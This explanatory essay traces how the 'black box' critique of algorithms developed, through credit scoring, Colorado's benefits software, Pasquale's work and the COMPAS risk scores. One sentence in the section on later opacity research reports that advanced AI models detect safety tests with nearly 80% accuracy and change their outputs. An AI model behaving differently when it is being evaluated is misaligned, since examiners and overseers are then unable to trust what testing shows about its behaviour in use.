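# How the black box critique of algorithms gave rise to AI ethics

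## What does it mean to call an algorithm a black box?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose inner workings they cannot. Engineers first used the phrase for electrical equipment. In the 2000s and 2010s, legal scholars, social scientists and journalists applied it to the algorithms that lenders, courts, employers and websites were using to judge people, and objected that nobody outside could examine the methods. AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence, and who should answer for the results. By one account, the field grew out of that objection. Testing this account first requires knowing what the critics objected to, because they have used "black box" for several different complaints.

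### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. She enters an income of £30,000 a year, debts of £12,000, two missed payments, and fourteen months at her current address. The bank's computer returns a score of 480. The bank lends only to applicants who score 500 or above, so it refuses her.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a person or a computer can carry out. The one that produced her score contains a model, a mathematical function that turns inputs into a score, a label or a piece of text. Banks usually fit such a function to data. This bank marked each of its records of past borrowers as "repaid" or "defaulted". It then ran a second algorithm that used these records, called the training data, to adjust the numbers in the function until the scores separated the two groups as well as possible. In everyday use, "the algorithm" covers both the fitting and the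 scoring.

How much can the applicant work out from her refusal? Here are two models the bank might be using, with income and debt in thousands of pounds:

- Model A: score = 500 + (4 × income) − (5 × debt) − (40 × missed payments)
- Model B: score = 340 + (10 × months at address)

Models A and B both give her exactly 480. If the bank uses Model A, she can get the loan by paying off £4,000 of debt. If it uses Model B, paying off the debt would make no difference, and she only needs to wait two months. Her single result fits either model and countless others, including models that use facts about her that the bank bought elsewhere and never asked her for. She also cannot tell whether the bank turns down people from her neighbourhood more often than others, because she would need to see many applications and has seen only her own.

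A second trial would help, because an applicant identical to her except for debts of £8,000 would score 500 under Model A and 480 under Model B. The bank can run thousands of such trials in an afternoon, but she cannot.

### From sealed equipment to settled facts

The phrase "black box" spread among engineers during the Second World War. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Radiation Laboratory, which worked on radar, engineers housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. Cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in machines and living things, then adopted the idea. In *Building the Black Box*, the historian Elizabeth Petrick describes how they extended it from electronics to the human brain during the 1950s and 1960s.

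The psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby gave the problem a general form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An engineer receives a sealed box and must deduce what he can about its contents by applying any voltage or shock to the input terminals and watching what happens at the output terminals. Ashby mentions a literal case in which someone had to decide, without opening a faulty secret bomb-sight, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. He also imagines an experimenter testing a box that has fallen from a flying saucer and keeping a timed record, which Ashby calls a protocol. At 11.18 the experimenter does nothing and the box hums at 240 cycles per second; at 11.19 he pushes a switch marked K and the note rises to 480. Ashby concludes that everything anyone can learn about the box comes from rearranging this record.

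Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that indefinitely many electrical networks can produce the same outward behaviour, so even from a complete record of inputs and outputs, an observer cannot establish which mechanism is inside. But a long record does allow prediction, which was often all the engineer wanted. Ashby did not object to the box staying closed. He compared the experimenter to a child who learns to move a door's latch by turning the handle, without seeing the mechanism that links the two.

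The French sociologist Bruno Latour, in *Science in Action* (1987), borrowed the term from the cyberneticians and asked how boxes come to be closed. The book opens with a computer scientist in Paris in 1985 calling up a picture of the DNA double helix on an Eclipse computer. The helix and the computer are both black boxes to him, and he has no reason to think about the inside of either. Latour then goes back to 1951, when James Watson and Francis Crick did not know whether DNA had two strands or three, and to 1980, when the engineers building the Eclipse could not get it to run reliably. He later called the process of settling such questions "blackboxing". Once a machine runs well or scientists have agreed on a fact, people attend only to what goes in and what comes out, and they stop noticing the work behind it because that work succeeded.

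A black box in Latour's sense doesn't require anyone to hide anything. A loan officer who reads a score off a screen is in the same position as the man in Paris. Somebody at the bank once argued about which past borrowers to include, how late a payment had to be before it counted as missed, and whether the cut-off should be 500 or 480, but the officer has no need to ask about any of this. Opening the box would not necessarily reveal those arguments, and Latour looks for them in the period before it closed. In one scene, the leader of the Eclipse team sneaks a look inside a rival firm's computer and thinks he sees the company's caution and bureaucracy in the circuit boards. On this view, a black box contains people and their decisions as well as components.

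### Secrecy, skill and scale

In a 2016 article, the sociologist Jenna Burrell examines why algorithms are opaque, or closed to understanding. She begins with the person being classified, who rarely knows how the classification was made and may not know all the inputs. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, summarise the three causes of opacity she identifies: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason.

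Suppose the bank uses Model A, which any clerk could follow, but keeps the formula secret. This is opacity by secrecy, and the bank could end it by publishing a single page. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, lists the legal remedies: compulsory disclosure, access for auditors, and exceptions to trade-secret protection where the public interest requires a review. Besold and Uckelman are more cautious, since secrecy can be hard to undo and sometimes should not be undone. Publishing Model B, for example, would give applicants a reason to lie about when they moved house.

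Suppose the bank now publishes the formula as several hundred lines of code. The applicant cannot read code, so she is no better off, although a programmer could tell her within the hour to pay down her debts. More disclosure will not help her. Teaching her to read code might, but it could take years. An adviser or consumer organisation that can read the code for her would help sooner.

The mismatch remains after both remedies if the bank replaces the formula with a neural network, a model built from many layers of simple connected calculations, that takes in a thousand facts about each applicant. The bank can publish every number in the network, and the programmer next door can read them all. In Model A each term contributes separately, so a reader can consider debt first and missed payments afterwards. In the network the effect of debt may depend on income, on address, and on both together.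 Four inputs make six pairs, while a thousand make 499,500, not counting groups of three. The philosopher Rémy Demichelis gives an example in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024), in which a reader who finds the value 0.42 at neuron 456 has no way of knowing what it means. The bank could go back to a simpler model, apply a separate method that estimates which inputs mattered in her case, or test how the network treats large numbers of applicants without examining its inside.

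Burrell's distinction between skill and mismatch is not entirely firm. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who understand how a model works may still be unable to examine it because it has too many connections. Their problem is not "illiteracy." Besold and Uckelman think that building systems that explain themselves can solve both problems, but that seems too quick. When the programmer explains Model A to the applicant, he translates something he already understands. With the network, nobody may have that understanding, so the explanation has to come from further analysis, which may be wrong.

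Later writers have revised Burrell's classification of opacity but kept its main point, that the remedy depends on the cause. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) groups secrecy with bad documentation and poor design as "accidental" opacity, which institutions should remove, and argues that they can only manage the kind that comes with complex models. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) adds uncertainty about the data, whose informational content can change as new methods and more data become available. Rost extends the scheme to systems that react to inspection, and cites evidence that the most advanced AI models detect safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their outputs. A loan model behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking, but an examiner with full access to one of these advanced models may still misjudge how it will behave in use.

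### Transparency, interpretability, explainability, accountability

Arguments about black boxes rely on these four words and often switch between them, even though the bank could satisfy some and not others.

Transparency is the disclosure of information about a model, including its data, its code, its error rates and the fact that the bank uses it. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model works from the model itself. A bank can be transparent about a neural network by publishing all its numbers, but people still won't be able to follow how it works. Model A is interpretable even if the bank keeps its points table secret.

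Explainability is the possibility of giving someone an understandable account of why a system produced a particular output. Besold and Uckelman are strict about what qualifies. "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" is a reason for refusing a loan, just as "because I said so" is a reason for denying a child more candy, but it explains nothing. They require an explanation to be relevant to the purpose of the question and to help the hearer act in a more informed way, though it need only approximate the truth. "With £4,000 less debt you would have had the loan" meets this standard. It answers what Demichelis calls a local question, why this person's application failed, but not the global question of what the model generally requires of borrowers. Such a statement can be true even if nobody can follow the system's workings, so a model can be explainable in this sense and still be a black box. Usage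 is unsettled, though. Demichelis reserves "explainability" for a complete and unambiguous mathematical account, which he thinks it is vain to hope for with neural networks.

Accountability is a relation between people in which someone must answer for what the system does and someone else must be able to correct or punish them. Rost takes three conditions for it from the political scientist Mark Bovens: a competent body can observe the conduct, demand a justification, and impose consequences. Publishing Model A gives such a body something to observe but does not create the body. But a regulator with the right powers can order the bank to stop using a network that neither of them understands.

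The philosopher Juan M. Durán, in *Beyond transparency* (2025), also doubts that seeing inside an algorithm is what justifies believing its output. He discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 identity photographs and reported 0.954 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An observer might trace which distances between the eyes and which curves of the mouth led to each label, and still have no good reason to think that a face reveals a criminal. Durán wants the justification to come from outside the algorithm, from the methods, expertise and scientific standards of the people who specified, coded and maintained it. He allows that a defender of transparency could reply that looking inside is how one might discover that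 the network was using features with no scientific bearing on crime. That is a fair answer, but the observer would already need to know which features bear on crime, because the network does not contain that knowledge.

### Two complaints in one metaphor

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale made the phrase famous in *The Black Box Society* (2015), where he also had in mind the flight recorder that logs data aboard a plane. His use of the phrase joined two complaints that can arise separately. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) describes the metaphor as doing "double duty", because it is both an epistemic diagnosis that we do not know how an algorithm works and a political critique that opacity keeps the public from scrutinising it.

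Only the political complaint applies to the secret points table, because the bank knows how the table works and has chosen not to tell its customers. If the bank used a neural network and opened it to every regulator and researcher who asked, only the epistemic complaint would apply. Technical illiteracy falls somewhere between the two, since the knowledge exists but only some people have it.

Longo and Kudina think the metaphor misleads even when the facts are right. They argue that talk of black boxes assumes that whatever matters politically lies inside the algorithm, in its code or training data, and that the algorithm is self-contained and acts on people from outside. This makes access to the interior look like the main political remedy. They call this a category mistake, a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose example was a visitor to Oxford who tours the colleges and libraries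 and then asks to see the university. How a system works is a different kind of question from what is at stake in it. Published code may mean nothing to the public, while ride-share drivers have learned to game surge pricing, the raising of fares when demand is high, without seeing Uber's algorithm.

This argument is persuasive against the claim that opening the box is enough, but weaker against the more modest claim that opening it sometimes matters a good deal. The drivers can learn from the outside because they use the system repeatedly, which gives them the long record that Ashby's experimenter relied on. The loan applicant has only one decision to learn from. Whether she should pay off £4,000 or wait two months depends on how the model works inside, and she can't discover that through interpretation. Yet even with a printout of Model B, she would still have to argue that fourteen months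 at an address is a poor reason to refuse a loan, and find someone at the bank who was obliged to listen.

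## What did Pasquale and his predecessors object to?

People complained about secret judgments of borrowers before they complained about algorithms. In 1970 the US Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act because it feared that companies would use their growing databases to harm consumers in ways the consumers wouldn't notice. The Act governs credit bureaus, which collect records of people's borrowing and sell them to lenders. According to *The Scored Society*, by the law professors Danielle Keats Citron and Frank Pasquale (2014), it gave people the right to inspect their records, demand corrections, and attach a note if a dispute stayed unresolved. In return, the industry gained broad immunity from defamation suits.

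A second law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, forbids discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which applies that law to credit scoring, requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If an American bank using Model B had refused the woman with fourteen months at her address, it would have had to tell her that she had not lived there long enough. She would then have known that paying off her debts would not help. The bank would not have had to tell her that each month was worth ten points.

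In 2003 Congress added a right to see the score itself, for a fee, along with four "key factors" behind it. Citron and Pasquale think these factors explain little. "Too many revolving accounts" is true of plenty of people with high scores, and the bureau doesn't have to reveal how much that factor counted. Few borrowers sue under the discrimination law, probably because a lawsuit costs more than they could win.

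The credit-reporting law deals mainly with the facts in a person's file. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum examined how computer programs use such facts. One of their examples is an automated loan program that marks applicants down for living in a low-income or high-crime neighbourhood. Every entry in such an applicant's file could be accurate, so a right to correct the file would not help. Friedman and Nissenbaum traced bias to prejudices already present in society, to technical choices in a program's design, and to its later use among people or in circumstances the designers had not planned for.

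Lucas Introna and Nissenbaum applied a similar argument to search engines in *Shaping the Web* (2000). Few people will find a site that a search engine leaves out or ranks far down the list. Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines favoured some kinds of site over others, that this was a political as well as a technical matter, and that search companies should disclose their ranking rules.

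### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that software was weakening two protections that government agencies, unlike banks, owe people. The first is the American constitution's guarantee of due process, which requires the government to give a person notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away something important. The second is that an agency making a general rule usually has to publish a proposal and let the public comment.

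Her main case is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to decide who qualified for food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. By April 2007 programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised, and the state took two years to fix it. The system also asked people seeking food stamps whether they were beggars. It made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Colorado's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%.

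Citron traces many of these errors to the translation of law into code. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. A programmer who does not know the field may code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The programmer has then in effect made a new rule that no legislator voted for and the public could not comment on. A woman who loses her food stamps cannot tell whether the computer has the wrong facts about her or the wrong version of the law. A hearing might not tell her either, because the Colorado system kept no record of the steps behind each decision. Citron returned to the problem of expertise in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), where she and Ryan Calo argue that the legitimacy of agencies rests on faith in what they know.

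Caseworkers in Colorado reviewed the computer's decisions before making them final, but still let through vast numbers of errors. Citron blames automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for further evidence. But the caseworkers clearly did not trust the system blindly. Officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around its faults, and caseworkers entered fictitious data to make it work. They may still have trusted it wherever nobody had yet reported a fault.

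Citron wanted agencies to keep an audit trail, a permanent record of the facts and rules behind each automated decision. She also wanted vendors to publish their source code, and agencies to test each system on hypothetical cases written by independent policy experts. Officials at hearings would have to explain how much they had relied on the computer. Finally, she asked courts weighing the cost of a hearing to consider its value to people outside the case. An expert paid to examine the software in a dispute over one child's Medicaid may find a fault that affects thousands of other people, which could justify an expense that would look extravagant for one child alone.

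These problems had little to do with difficult mathematics. State programmers had written Colorado's rules into tables they could read, but the tables contained errors. When Citron requested the tables and the programmers' notes under open-records law, she received only the lists of corrections.

### Due process for credit scores

*The Scored Society* extended the demand for due process to private companies, with credit scoring as the test case. Citron and Pasquale first object that credit scoring is opaque. FICO, which introduced its three-digit score in 1956, publishes the rough weight of each category of information, but a borrower cannot find out whether using 25% of her credit limit is better or worse for her score than using 15%.

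They also call the scores arbitrary. In a study of 500,000 files, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three main bureaus, while FICO's scale runs only from 300 to 850. This is a large gap, but the bureaus might hold different records about the same person, and then the data would be at fault, not the formula. Since outsiders cannot check, the figure is better support for the complaint that the scores are opaque than for the complaint that they are arbitrary.

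Their last complaint is that scoring can disadvantage women and minorities even when nobody intends it. A model may give low scores to migratory workers or people in low-paid service jobs, most of whom may belong to racial minorities. If past discrimination has made it harder for people to pay their bills, their late payments enter the training data as neutral evidence of unreliability. A low score also raises the borrower's interest rate, which makes the predicted default more likely.

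Citron and Pasquale divide scoring into four stages and propose different rights at each. People should be able to inspect and correct their data while a company gathers it. The calculation should ideally be public, or at least reviewed by experts behind closed doors. A company should notify people when it passes their score to someone else. Scoring systems used by employers, insurers or health-care companies should be licensed and regularly audited. Data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, were selling lists of rape victims and of people with AIDS, and licensing could keep such information out of scoring.

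They would also give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, access to the data, the source code and the programmers' notes. They suggest a tool that shows borrowers how different choices would affect their scores. For example, a woman with a bill thirty days overdue could pay it now with a very expensive short-term loan, or work overtime and pay it in forty days. The loan might be worth it if waiting would lower her score by 100 points, but not if it would lower it by five.

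Credit bureaus object that people would game a published formula. Citron and Pasquale partly agree. If everyone learned that the ideal number of credit accounts was four, people desperate for a loan would be the most likely to arrange to have four. But they reply that most evidence of creditworthiness is hard to fake, and that the objection does not apply to disclosure to regulators who must keep the formula confidential. The second reply is stronger, though it leaves borrowers relying on the regulator.

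The media scholar Kate Crawford and the law professor Jason Schultz also built on Citron's model in *Big Data and Due Process* (2014). They focused on what they called predictive privacy harms, which occur when a company infers something sensitive that a person never disclosed. *Algorithmic due process*, a set of online reading notes, describes a practical difficulty with a right to challenge such predictions. People usually don't know that somebody has decided which advertisement to show them, as they would if they were refused credit or a job, so an agency such as the FTC would have to watch on their behalf.

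### The one-way mirror

Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, combined many of these complaints in a general account of American business. He starts from an argument against regulation. The economist Friedrich von Hayek held that no central authority could gather all the scattered knowledge an economy depends on. Alan Greenspan, a former head of the US central bank, similarly claimed that regulators could only glimpse how modern finance works. Pasquale accepts that leaving markets alone might be reasonable if this ignorance were simply a fact about them, but he thinks businesses create much of it on purpose. The law helps them by protecting trade secrets far more firmly than it protects people's privacy.

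Pasquale uses "black box" to mean both a flight recorder and a sealed box, because companies and governments track people continuously, and those people cannot see how far the information travels or how anyone uses it. He compares this to a one-way mirror, because companies know the small details of our lives and we know next to nothing about how they use them. He objects to this imbalance, so a reader could accept a good deal of corporate secrecy and still object that borrowers have to give up so much of their privacy.

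Pasquale identifies three ways of keeping a black box closed. Real secrecy puts a barrier around information, such as a locked door or a password. Legal secrecy obliges people who know the information to keep quiet about it. Obfuscation is deliberate concealment once secrecy has failed, as when a company answers a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. The bank in the loan example could use all three by keeping its formula on a protected computer, forbidding its clerks to reveal it, and, if a court ordered disclosure, handing it over among a mass of other documents.

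Pasquale calls the result opacity, which he defines as "remediable incomprehensibility". In a note he contrasts it with a mystery, which nobody can solve. Because his definition assumes that opacity can be remedied, it fits badly with the third of Burrell's causes, the mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. Pasquale was mostly thinking of formulas "devised by legions of engineers and guarded by a phalanx of lawyers". He even argues that secrecy matters more than complexity at technology companies, because Google's engineers at least work on their own company's copy of the web. He writes mainly about companies and the laws that protect them, and little about neural networks. A year earlier, he and Citron had paid more attention to systems that might learn for themselves which correlations to use.

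Pasquale also mentions Latour's sense of the term, in which a black box is a result that people have stopped questioning. He writes that one purpose of the book is to raise enough questions about the results of internet and finance companies to keep those results from becoming black boxes in this sense.

### Counselling, videos and mortgages

Pasquale concentrates on reputation, search and finance. Reputation covers the scores and profiles that companies use to judge people. In 2008 the FTC sued the credit card company CompuCredit over a scoring model it had not disclosed to customers. The company had reduced people's credit partly because they used their cards for certain purchases, including personal counselling. A lender might have statistical grounds for this if couples in counselling are more likely to divorce and divorce leaves them short of money.

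Pasquale asks whether a credit card company should be entitled to raise a couple's interest rate for seeking marriage counselling and, if so, whether the couple should know. Disclosure settles only the second question, so someone still has to decide whether lenders may use this information at all. Couples who knew about the penalty could pay the counsellor in cash, but some might not go.

Pasquale asks why YouTube, which Google owns, so consistently beat other video sites in Google's video results. Google's defenders could say that YouTube had the best videos, and its critics could say that Google was promoting its own business. Either explanation would put YouTube at the top, just as Models A and B both gave the loan applicant 480. Pasquale objects that secrecy keeps the public from telling whether the ranking reflects a good-faith judgment or a conflict of interest, and he does not claim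 to know which it is.

In *Interview on Black Box Society* (2014), Pasquale also worried that when companies tailor search results to each person, people may drift into private worlds and lose the common one that nations, cities and even families rely on. Publishing the ranking formula would not prevent this.

Finance shows how little disclosure can achieve. During the 2000s, lenders bundled home loans and sold investors the right to the repayments. Credit scores helped make this possible by giving distant investors a single number for each borrower's risk. The investments came with documents, but a prospectus could run to hundreds of pages and refer to other documents, which referred to still others. Understanding a single investment might require reading thousands of pages. In 2013, five years after the financial crisis, a former member of the board that sets American accounting standards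 told the law professor Frank Partnoy and the journalist Jesse Eisinger that he absolutely did not trust banks' accounts.

Pasquale also borrows an argument from the finance scholar Amar Bhidé, who applies Hayek's criticism of centralisation to the banks. A loan officer in Phoenix would recognise a doubtful local applicant more easily than a manager hundreds of miles away, but national scoring standards replaced that officer's judgment with one method for the whole country, so when the method failed, it failed nationwide. Bhidé objects to centralisation, so publishing the scoring formula would not resolve his objection.

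Pasquale also objects to scoring people for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. In *Digital Social Science and the Challenge of Reflexivity*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2016) picks out a passage from the book in which Pasquale compares scoring people with predicting which of a thousand bridges will collapse next. Pasquale connects the unease about scoring to an old anxiety about applying the methods of natural science to society. A low score can weaken a borrower's finances by raising her interest rate, whereas an engineer's low score does not weaken a bridge.

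### Beyond disclosure

Pasquale describes transparency as "an interim step on the road to intelligibility", by which he means that people outside a company can make sense of what it does without understanding every part. Most drivers don't know how an engine works, he points out, but they can judge whether the car gets them to their destination safely. People can't judge a credit score or a search ranking in the same way, because they rarely learn what a fairer one would have given them.

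Disclosure rules can even make matters worse. When regulators demanded more information, financiers responded with more complicated transactions. Pasquale wants regulators to limit complexity that brings no substantial gain in efficiency. He writes that transactions nobody can explain to outsiders "may well be too complex to be allowed to exist". The proposal is bold, but it would be hard to apply. A regulator would have to decide how much gain is substantial, and much of the evidence would come from the companies that designed the transactions.

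*The Black Box Society* also proposes many practical reforms, and Nicole Dewandre's review, *The Human Condition and The Black Box Society*, summarises many of them. Pasquale wants lawmakers to decide how much each company must disclose, to whom and when. He thinks people should receive an explanation of decisions about them and be able to challenge those decisions. Intelligence agencies should keep tamper-proof records of their surveillance. Government should regulate dominant internet platforms as natural monopolies, and platforms should not be able to escape this by claiming that their rankings are free speech. It should also investigate financial companies as energetically as it investigates health care fraud.

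Pasquale also proposes public options, which are state-run services in search and finance that would operate alongside private ones. He argues that independent reviewers should soon be able to understand important decisions about finance and communications, and that these decisions should become part of the public record over the following decades.

Pasquale admits that all this would take time and money, and that companies would pass some of the expense on to their customers. Software can act on a copyright complaint in milliseconds, whereas a person needs longer to decide whether a website has used the material fairly. But he regards the existing penalties as trivial. The FTC called its $22.5 million fine against Google a record, and Google earned that much in about four hours. More disclosure would do little to change a company's conduct if the fines for breaking the rules stayed so small.

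### Critics and second thoughts

Reviewing *The Black Box Society* in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, Alan Rubel credits Pasquale with connecting several forms of obscurity to wider social problems. But he also asks what the metaphor contributes, and whether the boxes in reputation, search and finance have anything in common besides being obscure. The examples partly support this doubt. A penalty for counselling, a ranking that may favour its owner and an unreadable prospectus are wrong for different reasons, if they are wrong, and need different remedies. Pasquale can answer that in each case secrecy or complexity keeps outsiders from finding out whether anything is wrong, which is why he starts with obscurity.

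The New Republic's *The Moral Hazard of Big Data* praises Pasquale's case against the companies but doubts his reliance on regulators. Washington has its own black boxes, and they depend on corporate help. In "fusion centers", government and corporate data miners share information, and the government can cite national security and the companies trade secrecy to avoid scrutiny. A government this closely involved may not want to open the boxes. The objection uses Pasquale's own evidence, since he describes the line between state and market as fading.

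Dewandre, an adviser at the European Commission, thinks that Pasquale still relies too much on transparency. If the problem is a one-way mirror, the natural remedy is to let the people being watched see those watching them. She argues that this remedy makes the public spend its time looking for misconduct, and implies that bad behaviour is acceptable until somebody notices it. She would prefer people and companies to work out together what counts as proper conduct. Pasquale can partly answer her objection, since he would assign much of the watching to regulators and independent reviewers, and Dewandre prefers his idea of intelligibility to transparency. But she is right that disclosure depends on existing standards, as the counselling case shows.

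By 2018, when Wentao Guo and Jessie Levin interviewed him for *The Black Box Society: An Interview with Dr. Frank Pasquale*, Pasquale had decided that he had been too cautious. In the book he had tried to balance the public's right to know against companies' trade secrets, but he now thought that trade secrecy had no place in any system for ranking and rating people. The economist Darrick Hamilton had persuaded him that credit algorithms should be fully public and open to political dispute. Pasquale had also come to favour breaking up large technology companies, for instance by separating Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook, whereas the book had mostly proposed rules for their behaviour. His reason was that under the Trump administration he no longer expected regulators to carry out the modest reforms he had recommended.

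In 2020, he and the media scholar Benedetta Brevini edited a collection of articles about the book. Brevini and Pasquale (2020), in *Revisiting the Black Box Society by Rethinking the Political Economy*, call transparency the book's "foundational normative value", which gives some support to Dewandre's reading. They ask whether transparency is a first step towards better uses of algorithms, a demand that companies easily deflect, or something that makes matters worse by making the algorithmic ordering of people's lives seem respectable.

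Their collection emphasises political economy, the study of how political and economic power shape each other. Pasquale had already called for a revival of political economy in the final chapter of the book, but the collection shifted attention from what companies hide to what they are able to do. In it, Ifeoma Ajunwa describes employers who require workers to hand over intimate data and then prevent them from reviewing its use. Jonathan Obar argues that opening the black boxes is futile if individuals must make sense of the contents alone, and proposes ways to share that work more fairly. Brevini's article is about the energy and scarce materials that AI consumes.

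## How did a dispute over a secret risk score become a dispute over fairness?

Pasquale wrote mostly about companies that judge people as borrowers or customers. In 2016 the argument about secret scores moved to the criminal courts, where judges were consulting a program called COMPAS before deciding whether to release or imprison people.

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, rates from 1 to 10 how likely someone is to commit another crime. The statistics professor Tim Brennan and the corrections manager Dave Wells founded Northpointe, the company that sells it, in 1989, according to *Machine Bias*, which the American news organisation ProPublica published in May 2016. Northpointe now trades as equivant. The answers to the program's 137 questions come from defendants or their criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went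 to prison, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and whether the defendant thinks a hungry person has a right to steal, but none is about race.

Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing and had wanted to stay away from the courts, but judges saw the scores anyway. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecutor had recommended a year in the county jail. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge, James Babler, threw out Zilly's plea deal, called his risk assessment "about as bad as it could be" and gave him two years in state prison. After hearing Brennan's testimony, Babler cut the sentence to eighteen months, which he said he would probably have chosen if he had never seen the score.

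Northpointe told the public what kinds of information went into the scores but kept the weights a trade secret, an example of what Burrell calls opacity by secrecy.

### Loomis and the trade secret

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision. Loomis appealed, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided his case in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

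Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process, the same guarantee that Citron had invoked for people on benefits. Defendants are entitled to be sentenced on accurate information, and Loomis could not check the score's accuracy without knowing how Northpointe calculated it. He relied on a 1977 case in which US Supreme Court justices found that a Florida judge had denied a man due process by sentencing him to death partly on information his lawyers had not seen. He also objected that COMPAS scored him as a member of a group and took his gender into account.

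The Wisconsin judges replied that Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the sentencing judge. It listed 21 questions about his criminal history with the answers, including twelve earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any mistakes in these inputs. But he had no way to learn how much the arrests raised his score.

The secrecy hampered the court too. Loomis suspected that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that everyone took the same test and was then compared with others of the same sex. The judges never established who was right. They allowed the use of gender either way, because men reoffend more often than women and ignoring this would make the scores less accurate for both. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. She thought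 that "the court needed all the help it could get," but her colleagues had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

In July 2016 the court upheld the sentence, partly because the sentencing judge said he would have imposed exactly the same one without the score. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report to a judge that contains a COMPAS score must carry written warnings:

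- Northpointe has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

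The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the Wisconsin judges had failed to protect due process. The warnings seem a weak remedy, because a judge who reads them has several reasons to distrust a score of 9 but still can't tell whether the right number is 6 or 10.

The warning about minorities drew partly on ProPublica's investigation, which had appeared seven weeks before the ruling.

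### How reporters tested a closed system

ProPublica's reporters never saw the formula. They chose Broward County, Florida, because it was large, used COMPAS, and was subject to a strong open-records law. The sheriff's office there had adopted COMPAS in 2008 to help judges decide who could go free before trial, as an alternative to building another jail.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters requested and received two years of scores, covering all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scored before trial and used names and dates of birth to match them with public criminal records. When they checked 400 of the matches, just under 4% were wrong. They counted someone as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. They had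 two full years of information for 7,214 people.

The reporters treated scores of 5 or more as "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide said that supervising agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. They then counted how often the label turned out to be right:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
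| Lower risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had labelled higher risk. It was 45% for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). One of the false positives was Brisha Borden, a black eighteen-year-old who had picked up a child's unlocked bicycle and dropped it when a woman shouted at her. COMPAS gave her an 8, and two years later she had no new charges.

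Among people who did reoffend, the program had labelled 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants lower risk. This share is called the false negative rate (FNR). For example, Vernon Prater, who is white and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3 after a shoplifting arrest. He later went to prison for breaking into a warehouse.

The reporters tested whether black defendants scored higher simply because they had longer records. After adjusting for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, they found that black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score. When they counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, the false positive rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between the rates grew.

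Like Ashby's experimenter, the reporters worked only from a long record of what the box had done. They could show that the errors fell unequally, but they could not trace this to a particular question or weight. Just before publication, Northpointe told them that the formula included education and employment but did not give them the calculations.

Outside tests have other weaknesses. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that comparisons of this kind become unreliable for small groups, where chance alone can produce an alarming gap. They can also confuse bias with the effect of a legitimate factor that is more common in one group. The paper proposes testing whether a closed system still ranks groups differently after the auditor accounts for legitimate factors, though someone must still decide which factors are legitimate.

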